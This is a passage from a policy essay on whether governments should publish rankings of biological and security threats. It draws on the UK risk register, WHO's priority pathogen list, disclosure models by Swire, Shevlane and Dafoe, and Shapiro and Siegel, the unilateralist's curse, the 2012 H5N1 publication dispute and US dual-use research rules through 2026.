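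The United Kingdom offers a test of whether secrecy explains the neglect, since voters can't complain about a ranking they have never seen. The country has published a National Risk Register, drawn from a classified assessment, since 2008. For years the register listed pandemic influenza as one of the gravest risks, and the 2017 edition estimated that a flu pandemic could kill as many as 750,000 people. The same edition estimated that other emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, one of those other diseases, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

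The official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on preparedness in July 2024. *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2024), a summary by NHS Providers, a membership body for health service trusts, lists a flawed approach to risk assessment among the main failings and says that it led to inadequate planning. The government had planned for influenza, but that was not enough for Covid-19.

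To correct the faults she saw, Hallett recommended that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, a bad but plausible version of events that everyone plans for. She said they should consider a range of scenarios and ask how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it. They should also examine how risks could combine and develop over the long term, how each would affect vulnerable people, and what the country has the capacity to handle. Each UK nation should have an assessment that fits its own circumstances.

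The low estimate for emerging diseases was in a public document, where anyone could have questioned it, but publication alone did not produce enough scrutiny to change the planning. The institutions that were supposed to use the assessments may be part of the reason. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the Scottish cabinet's sub-committee on resilience had last met in April 2010, although its minutes recorded a full programme of work, which other bodies took over. Scotland's chief medical officer had only a limited role in pandemic preparedness, and the country relied substantially on the UK government for scientific advice, which left it poorly placed to challenge a UK assessment. In Wales the inquiry found a "very complicated array" of committees, teams, groups and sub-groups. When so many bodies share responsibility, each can assume that another has checked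 the estimates.

Defenders of publication can fairly reply that the register revealed too little. In its response to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) described the August 2023 edition as the most transparent so far, with more information from the classified assessment than ever before. Earlier readers had less information, so the British case does not prove that a fuller register would have failed too. But even without further disclosure, readers could have seen that the estimate of up to 100 deaths was odd, because the SARS outbreak of 2003, caused by another coronavirus, had killed nearly 800 people worldwide.

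The government broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. It said that it now updates the classified assessment several times a year and has sought more outside challenge, including a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. It had made some of these changes before the inquiry reported, so Hallett's recommendations did not prompt all of them.

The inquiry did secure a public answer, though only after the disaster. The chair gave the four governments six months to respond, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and they did. The UK government later said it would track its commitments on a dashboard. An inquiry with legal powers can demand documents that the public has never seen and question the officials who wrote them. GAO does something similar for Congress without making secret rankings public. Publication can help journalists and scientists alert such bodies to a problem, but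 accountability still requires someone with the authority to demand an answer.

### Coordination: the World Health Organization's list

Publication makes a larger difference when the people who need to act work for different governments and companies. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, no licensed vaccine was available. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in December 2015 by publishing its first list of diseases that could cause an emergency and lacked adequate vaccines or treatments. The 2018 version included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), along with "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to infect people.

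WHO has little money of its own for developing vaccines. The list works because research funders, laboratories and companies can see which diseases the others are likely to take seriously. A funder in Norway can pay for a vaccine trial with more confidence if a laboratory elsewhere is likely to develop the diagnostic test. For some listed diseases, WHO also publishes research plans and describes the features a useful vaccine would need, so companies know what to aim for.

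The 2024 revision changed the approach. More than 200 scientists considered 1,652 pathogens, most of them viruses, and grouped them by family. They named priority pathogens and also chose "prototype" pathogens that researchers can study to learn about a whole family. What researchers learn from a prototype may help against a relative that has not yet caused an outbreak.

Some evidence suggests that WHO's list influenced where money went. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, launched in January 2017 with $460 million from governments and charities. It chose its first three targets, MERS, Lassa and Nipah, from the list. Companies could expect little profit from vaccines against any of the three, so commercial demand is unlikely to explain the choice.

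It is harder to show that publication caused the spending. The fund's founders were reacting to the same Ebola epidemic as WHO and would probably have raised money without a list. They could also have asked WHO privately which diseases to choose. The list probably influenced where the money went more than how much was raised. Still, a private briefing reaches only the people WHO thinks to invite. A university laboratory in any country can cite a public list in a grant application, and a clearance system could hardly include all of these laboratories.

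#### Telling rivals about dangerous capabilities

WHO's members mostly want the same thing from a vaccine, whereas rival states and AI companies have more reason to withhold information. Even so, they may sometimes gain from sharing it. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, discussed priorities for AI safety research in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises where they broadly agreed. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information because an accident anywhere harms the whole industry.

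The argument extends to tests of dangerous capabilities. If a company or country discovers that a new AI system could help criminals worldwide, it may want to warn its rivals so that they can reduce the risk too. A developer's safeguards are less useful if criminals can switch to a competitor's model. Song and colleagues also think that rivals could benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. They make an exception for methods of drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, which could be too sensitive to share.

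The argument is strongest for threats that hurt every party, such as crime. It is weaker for a capability that one state might want to use against another, because the rival also learns from the warning what is possible. A company might likewise hesitate to reveal how capable its unreleased model is. The document sets out research priorities and does not study what companies have done, so it is evidence that experts find such sharing plausible but not that companies do it. It also mainly supports telling rivals, which a company can do privately. Publication becomes useful when the developers who need the warning are too numerous or too obscure to contact, as they may be when anyone can download and modify a model.

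### Costs that do not involve attackers

Even if no attacker reads a public ranking, it can do harm by misleading the people it is meant to help. Secret rankings can mislead too, but a public one reaches readers who have less chance to ask the authors how to interpret the numbers.

False precision is the easiest of these drawbacks to document. The 2006 assessment estimated how a disease would spread using models that follow people from susceptible to exposed, infected and removed. Parnell and colleagues found that these models needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list, even anthrax, and that the results gave an "illusion" of precision. Multiplying long chains of probabilities added to the problem. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion. If an expert guesses half the true probability at each of ten stages, the result will be about a thousand times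 too small.

More computing doesn't solve this. The 2017 version covered 37 agents and more than five billion scenarios, and ran the consequence estimates 10,000 times for each scenario with predicted impacts. Yet its expert survey had only 15 respondents, most of them terrorism specialists. GAO reported that DHS now recorded whether each expert's answer came from official reporting or was the expert's own opinion, which is a sensible improvement that a public ranking could adopt. The National Academies' 2018 committee avoided much of the problem by using five broad levels and no numbers.

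A precise ranking within one category of threat can also obscure how serious that category is compared with others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, objected that the DHS process did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats, including natural disease. An agent at the top of a bioterrorism list may still deserve less money than seasonal flu. Specialists know this, but newspaper readers who see only the phrase "the top threat" may not.

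Political pressure is harder to measure. Rankings affect budgets, so many people have a stake in the order. GAO found that DHS's biodefence laboratory based its research agenda mainly on gaps that the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had identified, and the health department used related DHS assessments to decide which drugs and vaccines the country needed. Lobbying over a secret ranking comes mostly from other agencies, but publication allows vaccine companies, campaigners and foreign governments to join in. A foreign government might, for example, object to seeing a local disease near the top.

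The 2006 assessment contains only hints of such pressure. DHS presented its results as a ranking of agents partly because officials elsewhere in government had said they expected one. The committee also suspected that the hidden constant was meant to make the results less alarming. Neither shows that anyone moved an agent up or down. Publication might help resist such pressure, because an agency that has published its method and last year's ranking must explain any sudden change. The 2018 committee gave itself some protection by publishing its method before it ranked anything.

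The most serious drawback of a published ranking may be that people neglect the threats it omits. In *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council refused to list any future threats because technology was changing too quickly. The 2018 committee made a milder version of this point in its advice about fixed pathogen lists.

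A list can also reinforce itself. DHS's laboratory gave priority to poorly understood agents that had a large effect on the assessment's results. This is a sensible way to improve estimates for agents already on the list, but it produces little evidence about others, which then have a weaker case for inclusion next time. Publication can spread this bias to universities and foreign governments that copy the priorities, but it also lets a scientist who works on an omitted threat point out the gap, which is hard to do with a secret list.

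Disease X is a placeholder that reminds funders to expect a surprise, but researchers can't test a vaccine against it. WHO's other remedy, work on a known relative of a new pathogen, is more practical. When Covid-19 appeared, scientists at Oxford had already made an experimental vaccine for MERS, which is caused by a related coronavirus, and they used the same carrier virus for their Covid-19 vaccine.

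## Weighing the gains against the harms

A reviewer who has estimated how much a ranking would help attackers and how much it would help defenders still has to compare the two, and the estimates are rarely in the same units. For example, a reviewer might have to weigh the risk that a terrorist group could take up a weapon it had overlooked against the chance that hospitals could buy better tests. Scholars have published several models for making such comparisons, but they wrote about computer security, AI research and counterterrorism, so a reviewer has to check which of their assumptions apply to threat rankings.

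### Swire on hidden defences

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to reconcile two slogans: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer-security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from the Second World War.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses a pit covered by leaves to illustrate when secrecy helps defenders. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit falls in, but anyone who saw it happen, or heard about it, will walk around it. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. It loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Hackers can do all of this to a firewall that thousands of companies use, so hiding its design achieves little. Openness also gives the designers a reason to fix flaws quickly,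 which Swire called the security-enhancing effect. That effect ends once defenders have fixed everything they can, and publicising a flaw that can't be fixed only alerts more attackers to it.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 article, which sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source software is his example of disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Disclosing military secrets does the reverse. Disclosing information already in the public domain makes little difference to either side. The hard case, which Swire calls "information sharing", is information that would help both sides a lot. His abstract, which Farber forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* (2004), gives the example of sharing between the FBI and the CIA.

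Many threat rankings probably belong in the hard case. On the attackers' side, biology resembles the military. Secrecy makes sense when probing a defence is "impossible, expensive, or pointless", as *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), puts it. A terrorist group can't cheaply test whether a hospital laboratory would recognise an engineered microbe, so an account of such gaps could stay useful to attackers for years. The defenders, however, are very unlike an army. Swire thought secrecy suited the military partly because commanders know who is on their side and can order them to improve the defences. Disclosure does more good when there are many outside users, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. Hospitals, vaccine companies and foreign health ministries fit that description well.

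Swire rated each effect in his model only as high or low, so when both are high, a reviewer knows there is a trade-off but not how to resolve it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model "semi-mathematical" for this reason.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on whether a defence exists

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics argued, as people do in computer security, that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed the actual models to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that the critics had applied these conclusions to AI research without checking whether it met the same conditions.

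In their framework, how much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The zone differs between parts of the same publication, as a scientific insight helps highly capable attackers most, while finished code helps those who could not have written it.

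How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will now work on it, whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on all of these. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with master-key systems. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, but he found no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. If scientists had published their research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own.

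Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect openness to improve security when attackers already have the knowledge or can't use it, and when defenders can quickly build a cheap, effective defence and get people to adopt it. Swire's conditions overlap with theirs, but he focuses mainly on how fast attackers learn, while they give more weight to whether defenders can act on the warning. Under their test, the case for publishing in biology is weak when no treatment is in sight. They mention HIV, which still had no vaccine, but allow that a treatment available within a reasonable time could tip the balance towards publication.

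Shevlane and Dafoe also thought openness was less suitable for AI research than for software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects fakes helps only if companies can afford to run it, and attackers can use a freely available detector to weed out the fakes it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from examples without measuring any attacks, and they left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight.

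Unlike a research paper, a threat ranking contains little that anyone could use to build something dangerous. It helps defenders mainly by warning them, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. A warning is much more useful when defenders had overlooked the danger, but attackers may have overlooked it too. Neither side would learn much from an entry on anthrax, but an entry like in situ synthesis, which surprised even a member of the 2018 committee, might be news to both.

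One of their recommendations is harder to apply to rankings. They think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it, and should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. This is sensible for unpublished work, since otherwise every institute could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it goes too far for entries that have been in print for years, since the field cannot take those back.

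### Shapiro and Siegel on attempts and successes

The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) also model attackers' choices in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* In their model, a government and a terrorist group search for the same weaknesses, the government to fix them and the terrorists to attack them. General information, such as data on how a power grid works, speeds up both searches. If defenders find and fix weaknesses much faster than terrorists find them, releasing the information reduces losses even though terrorists use it too. Every month terrorists spend looking for a better target also gives defenders another month to protect it.

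Disclosing a weakness the government already knows about makes terrorists more likely to learn of it but can make an attack less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel therefore reject the rule that officials should withhold anything that might encourage an attack. They would disclose a weakness more readily when terrorists probably know about it already. For example, anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol. But if airport swabs routinely missed a class of explosives, terrorists would need to do substantial research to find out, so Shapiro and Siegel would keep that secret.

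They argue for openness because they believe a whole society can analyse information better than a terrorist group can. That belief was easy to defend in 2010, when their example of a weak opponent was the Weather Underground, a 1970s American group with almost no capacity for research. It is harder to defend in 2026, when a group without researchers can ask an AI model to do some of the work. And in biology, defenders who find a weakness first may still need years to fix it.

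### A worked example

Nobody has good numbers for any of this, including how often public warnings attract attackers, but arithmetic can still show which guesses a decision depends on. The formula is simple:

expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt × chance it succeeds × damage

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency keeps its ranking to itself, the chance of an attempted attack is 2% a year, an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years if later losses count as much as earlier ones. The agency could instead do one of three things.

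- **Full release.** Publishing everything raises the chance of an attempt by 30%, to 2.6% a year, and the chance of success by 10%, to 11%. After two years, new defences cut the chance of success by 25%.
- **Summary release.** Publishing the list and broad levels, without the reasons or the gaps in defences, raises attempts by 10% and doesn't help attackers succeed. After two years, defences cut success by 20%.
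- **Restricted sharing.** Sending the full ranking to selected companies, hospitals and agencies has no effect on attackers. Defences improve after only one year, but they cut success by just 8% because fewer people are working on them.

| Option | Yearly loss before defences improve | Yearly loss afterwards | Ten-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million |
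| Full release | $28.6 million | $21.45 million | $228.8 million |
| Summary release | $22 million | $17.6 million | $184.8 million |
| Restricted sharing | $20 million | $18.4 million | $185.6 million |
| Restricted sharing with a 10% chance of a leak | $20.86 million | $19.19 million | $193.6 million |

Shapiro and Siegel give a reason to expect restricted sharing to produce less, even though 8% may seem low. Officials have to know which experts to ask and what those experts need to see. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past a US border-screening system by degrading their fingerprints, and that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would largely solve the problem. The system's managers had never thought of this tactic, so they had no reason to send the data to experts who might identify it.

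In the last row, the restricted version has a 10% chance of leaking at the start. A leak would affect attackers as much as full release without further improving defences, so the ten-year loss would be $265.4 million, the worst result in the example. Allowing for that chance, the expected loss is about $193.6 million. If the chance of a leak were above about 18%, the agency would do better to share nothing.

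The comparison is a little unfair to restricted sharing, because some defenders would also read a leaked copy, and an agency that publishes a summary still has the full ranking in its files. If that full ranking also had a 10% chance of leaking, the expected loss from summary release would rise to about $190.3 million. An article on the website Just Security argued that secrets are coming out sooner on average, which raises the expected harm from disclosure. It was about intelligence operations, but the same problem applies to a ranking that has to stay secret for ten years.

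#### Which guesses matter

Releasing a summary is better than restricted sharing without a leak by only $0.8 million, which is far too small a difference to guide a decision. If the summary raised attempts by 11% instead of 10%, it would be the worse of the two.

The case against full release is more robust. With the same two-year wait, full release beats the baseline only if defences cut the chance of success by about 38%. The first two years cost $57.2 million, which leaves $142.8 million of the baseline's $200 million for the other eight. That is $17.85 million a year, about 38% less than $28.6 million.

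The speed of the defence matters too. Even if new defences were ready on the day of release, they would have to cut attackers' success by about 30% to cancel out attackers' gains from publication. If they took five years, they would have to cut it by about 60%. After seven years, even a perfect defence would come too late to make up the loss within the decade. This is why a flaw that programmers can patch in weeks and a disease that needs a new vaccine can call for opposite decisions, even if publication helps attackers equally.

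The most doubtful assumption in the example is that full release raises attempts for the whole ten years, because nobody knows how quickly attackers lose interest. If attempts fell back to 2% after two years, full release would cost $189.2 million, well below the baseline, but the cost of summary release would also fall, to $172 million.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table treats the options as one-time choices. In practice, an agency can withhold a ranking now and still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, the totals therefore understate the value of waiting. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm if people die in an attack that a warning would have prevented.

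Averages also don't show how the losses are spread. In the baseline, the expected loss of $200 million reflects about a 98% chance of no successful attack during the decade and a 2% chance of one that costs $10 billion on average. That average could come from attacks that always cost $10 billion, or from attacks that cost $1 billion 99 times out of 100 and $901 billion the other time. The formula gives the same answer for both, but a government could reasonably pay much more to avoid even a small chance of a $901 billion attack.

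The example also assumes that the damage stays fixed. A ranking might lead attackers to a deadlier weapon, and if it doubled the average damage, no defence in the table would make up for that. Release might also help hospitals prepare and save more of the victims, which would count in its favour. Attackers can also move to another weapon when defences against their favourite improve. Shapiro and Siegel show that it can be sensible for a government to withhold information that would protect one target if releasing it would lead attackers to a more valuable one. In a ranking with twelve entries, this problem arises for each entry.

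A single total doesn't show who bears the harm. A rich country might publish a ranking, buy the new vaccine and benefit overall, while a poorer country that can't afford the vaccine faces more attempted attacks. If the rich country gains more than the poorer one loses, the total still makes publication look like a success.

The people who decide how much to spend on protection usually don't bear all the harm from an attack. In Shapiro and Siegel's example, the owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for repairs after an attack but not for all of the neighbours' medical care, so the owner spends too little on protection. The same happened with nuclear power stations after the September 11 attacks, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that guards must be able to defeat. The Commission left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence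 assessments, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Public reports by congressional auditors later helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A threat ranking can create this kind of pressure only if the public hears about it.

Officials may also prefer secrecy because it protects them from blame. If terrorists attack a target that an agency has publicly identified, the agency can expect blame, but few people will learn that a withheld warning could have helped. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article by Swire on how far such incentives can move disclosure from what would be best for society. An agency that fills in the formula itself may therefore be tempted to overestimate how much disclosure would help attackers and underestimate how much it would help defenders.

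### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has assumed that a single agency decides whether to publish. Often several people hold the same information, and any one of them can publish it. Suppose that ten institutes each hold a ranking that would do more harm than good if it became public, and that each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

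Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and gave the general formula. If each of N holders has a probability p of wrongly publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In their model, everyone wants the best for society and estimates the value of publishing with some random error, but the most optimistic person decides for everybody. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

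Bostrom and colleagues include the hydrogen bomb among their historical examples. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this did more harm than good, which is fair, but the case shows how little the governments' caution could do once someone else chose to publish.

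The curse applies directly to restricted sharing. If ten recipients each had about a 1% chance of releasing the ranking, the chance of a leak would be about 10%. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of a leak would be about 40%, and the expected loss in the worked example would rise to about $218 million, well above the baseline. Even four such recipients would make sharing worse than keeping the ranking secret. These figures hold only if the recipients err independently. Recipients who trained together and read the same guidance will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one publishes would be lower than 40%, but the others would be less likely to notice when one of them is wrong.

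Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for holders to make themselves less likely to act alone. Holders can share their reasoning before anyone decides, although this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share information. A lone holder can assume that everyone else has decided against publication, and publish only if the case still seems strong. Holders can also all agree to follow an existing rule or a majority vote. If ten holders with independent 5% chances of error voted, a majority would wrongly favour publication only about three times in a million. Real committees would do much worse, because their members share too many assumptions for their errors to be independent.

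#### When deference suppresses a warning

The same calculation applies to vetoes. If ten officials must all approve a warning that ought to go out, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A clearance process that gives every department a veto therefore replaces a bias toward publishing with a bias toward withholding.

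Deferring to others can keep people silent even when nobody has a veto. Under one suggested rule, someone who holds sensitive information should publish it only if a majority of the other holders would agree. If ten scientists all think a warning should go out, but each guesses that the rest would object, nobody publishes it. People who can't discuss a secret freely are especially likely to guess wrong.

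Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops this objection and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress was started by someone whose contemporaries disapproved.

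Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders, but this helps less with a threat ranking, because outsiders who haven't read it can't judge how dangerous it is. Their best reply is that the right amount of deference depends on existing pressures. A rule that makes people hesitate is probably an improvement where scientists win prizes for publishing first, but it worsens an existing reluctance to speak where officials already risk their careers by doing so. Several of the biosecurity specialists whom 80,000 Hours interviewed thought their field was already too secretive. If they are right, more deference there would mostly stop warnings that ought to go out.

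## Deciding who reviews a release: evidence from dual-use biology

An agency must still choose who reviews a ranking before release, whatever rule it adopts about deferring to others. The reviewers' advice may depend on who they are, how early they see the draft and what they are free to recommend. All three affected a dispute in 2011 and 2012, in which a US advisory board reviewed two papers on bird flu, changed its advice within about four months and ended up divided. The papers described dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research that has legitimate aims but produces results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

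### The H5N1 papers

Health officials have feared since the late 1990s that H5N1, a deadly bird flu, might start to spread between people. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gathered a panel of experts, who called for experiments on how this could happen. NIH then funded several, including one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which are a good model for how flu spreads between people.

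The danger of the bird flu work was foreseeable. In 2004 a National Academies panel led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, which became known as the "deadly sins". *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a Scientific American reprint of a May 2012 Nature article, reports that Paul Keim thought the work included at least two of them. Keim was acting chair of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts managed by NIH. But a member of the 2006 panel recalled that it had looked hard at laboratory safety, while dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". In 2007 the NSABB had urged the government to write guidelines for identifying such projects at the start, but scientists resisted more paperwork and little came of it.

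The board began its review with finished manuscripts, sent by courier to eight members from 12 October 2011 with instructions to destroy them after reading. The whole board soon joined in and spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended a restriction before. In 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, though Keim later wished the board had spent longer reviewing them.

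The government accepted the advice in late December. Keim said that the researchers hated it, the people who would not get the data hated it, and the government hated it "because they couldn't figure out how to do it". In February, WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva. The attendees, mostly academic flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. They then revised their manuscripts, and NIH asked the board to review the papers again.

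### How the board split

The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications and on condition that he added nothing that would help someone make a more dangerous virus. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

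| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Were the data immediately enabling? | No. The viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, in Fouchier's paper. His viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain. |
| Could disease surveillance use them? | Yes. Knowing the mutations might improve monitoring of animals and people, and help officials choose and stockpile vaccines. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. |
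| What would redaction cost in international cooperation? | Other countries might think the United States was withholding useful health information, which could damage pandemic preparedness. | Cooperation is essential, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits in the near term. |

The most striking disagreement was over how dangerous the virus was, a question of fact on which 18 people still differed after reading the same manuscript and questioning its author. Keim said even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about this. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against, complained that he had too little time to assess new data, some of which had not been peer reviewed. More time might have narrowed the disagreement, but it would not have settled whether surveillance teams could use the results.

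The minority had a good point that the existing surveillance system was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Information that would help a better system doesn't necessarily help the existing one. The majority's point about cooperation seems stronger to me than its point about surveillance, because countries where the virus was common would have had reason to resent being refused the data.

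The board changed its advice between November and March partly because it had new information and rewritten papers, and partly because it had fewer options. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective release quickly. Such a system might also have endangered an agreement on sharing flu samples that WHO members had reached in 2011 after years of argument. By the time of the vote, members could in practice only recommend publishing Fouchier's paper or suppressing it. We therefore can't tell from the 12 to 6 vote how many of them thought unrestricted publication was the best policy. Keim and several others still preferred controlled access.

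#### The missing channel

Both sides agreed that the country needed a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them. NSABB called the need for such a system "critical". It expected more findings in the very near future that some researchers and health officials ought to see but that would be too dangerous to spread widely.

So in November the board had recommended something no one could carry out. A committee reviewing a threat ranking could easily do the same, because sharing it with trusted partners can seem sensible to people who don't have to arrange it. Before the review, the agency needs to find out who could legally receive a restricted version and how it would reach them. If it finds no workable way to share the ranking, it should tell the reviewers that their only options are to publish it or keep it secret.

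### US rules from 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released a policy that required federal agencies to identify and monitor the risky projects they funded. The policy followed the board's long-standing advice to catch problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready. Keim objected that the policy did not require review by disinterested people.

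A September 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported that federally funded scientists working with any of 15 listed pathogens, including H5N1 and Ebola, had to alert their institutions to potential dual-use concerns. Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017.

In May 2024 the White House overhauled its rules for risky pathogen studies. More studies would need special review, although the new policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times his disappointment that the public would not get detailed information.

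The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaced all of these. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research on a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct agent.

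Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as selecting research for review by its potential consequences rather than by a limited list of pathogens. Fink's panel had also defined its categories by what an experiment does, but now a scientist can't avoid review just because the pathogen isn't on a list. This is consistent with the 2018 National Academies committee's advice about fixed lists.

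Judging experiments by their potential harm creates uncertainty, because reasonable experts may disagree about whether an experiment could seriously harm society, whereas anyone can check whether a pathogen is on a list. Lipsitch thought officials might apply the new policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that about half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

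#### What the 2026 policy requires

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition of dangerous research. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application. If the project might qualify, the scientist analyses its risks and benefits with an institutional committee of at least five life-science experts, none with a conflict of interest. The scientist must consider informational as well as biological risks, and the policy includes information hazards among the possible harms to society.

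A single federal body then reviews these borderline projects, normally within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. They must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, which partly answers Keim's objection. However, the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and it only advises them. Critics of the 2012 board worried similarly about its dependence on NIH.

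The body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists report no concern. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years. A scientist who abandons a harmless project out of caution faces no comparable penalty, and nobody audits for that mistake. The rules therefore encourage restraint, regardless of how much is warranted.

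The provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" giving risky manuscripts more scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, scientists must describe their precautions in a cover letter. Most of the formal review happens before the experiment, as the 2012 board wanted, but a surprising result could still reach an editor who has no procedure for reviewing it. The policy also does not create the controlled channel that both sides of that board asked for.

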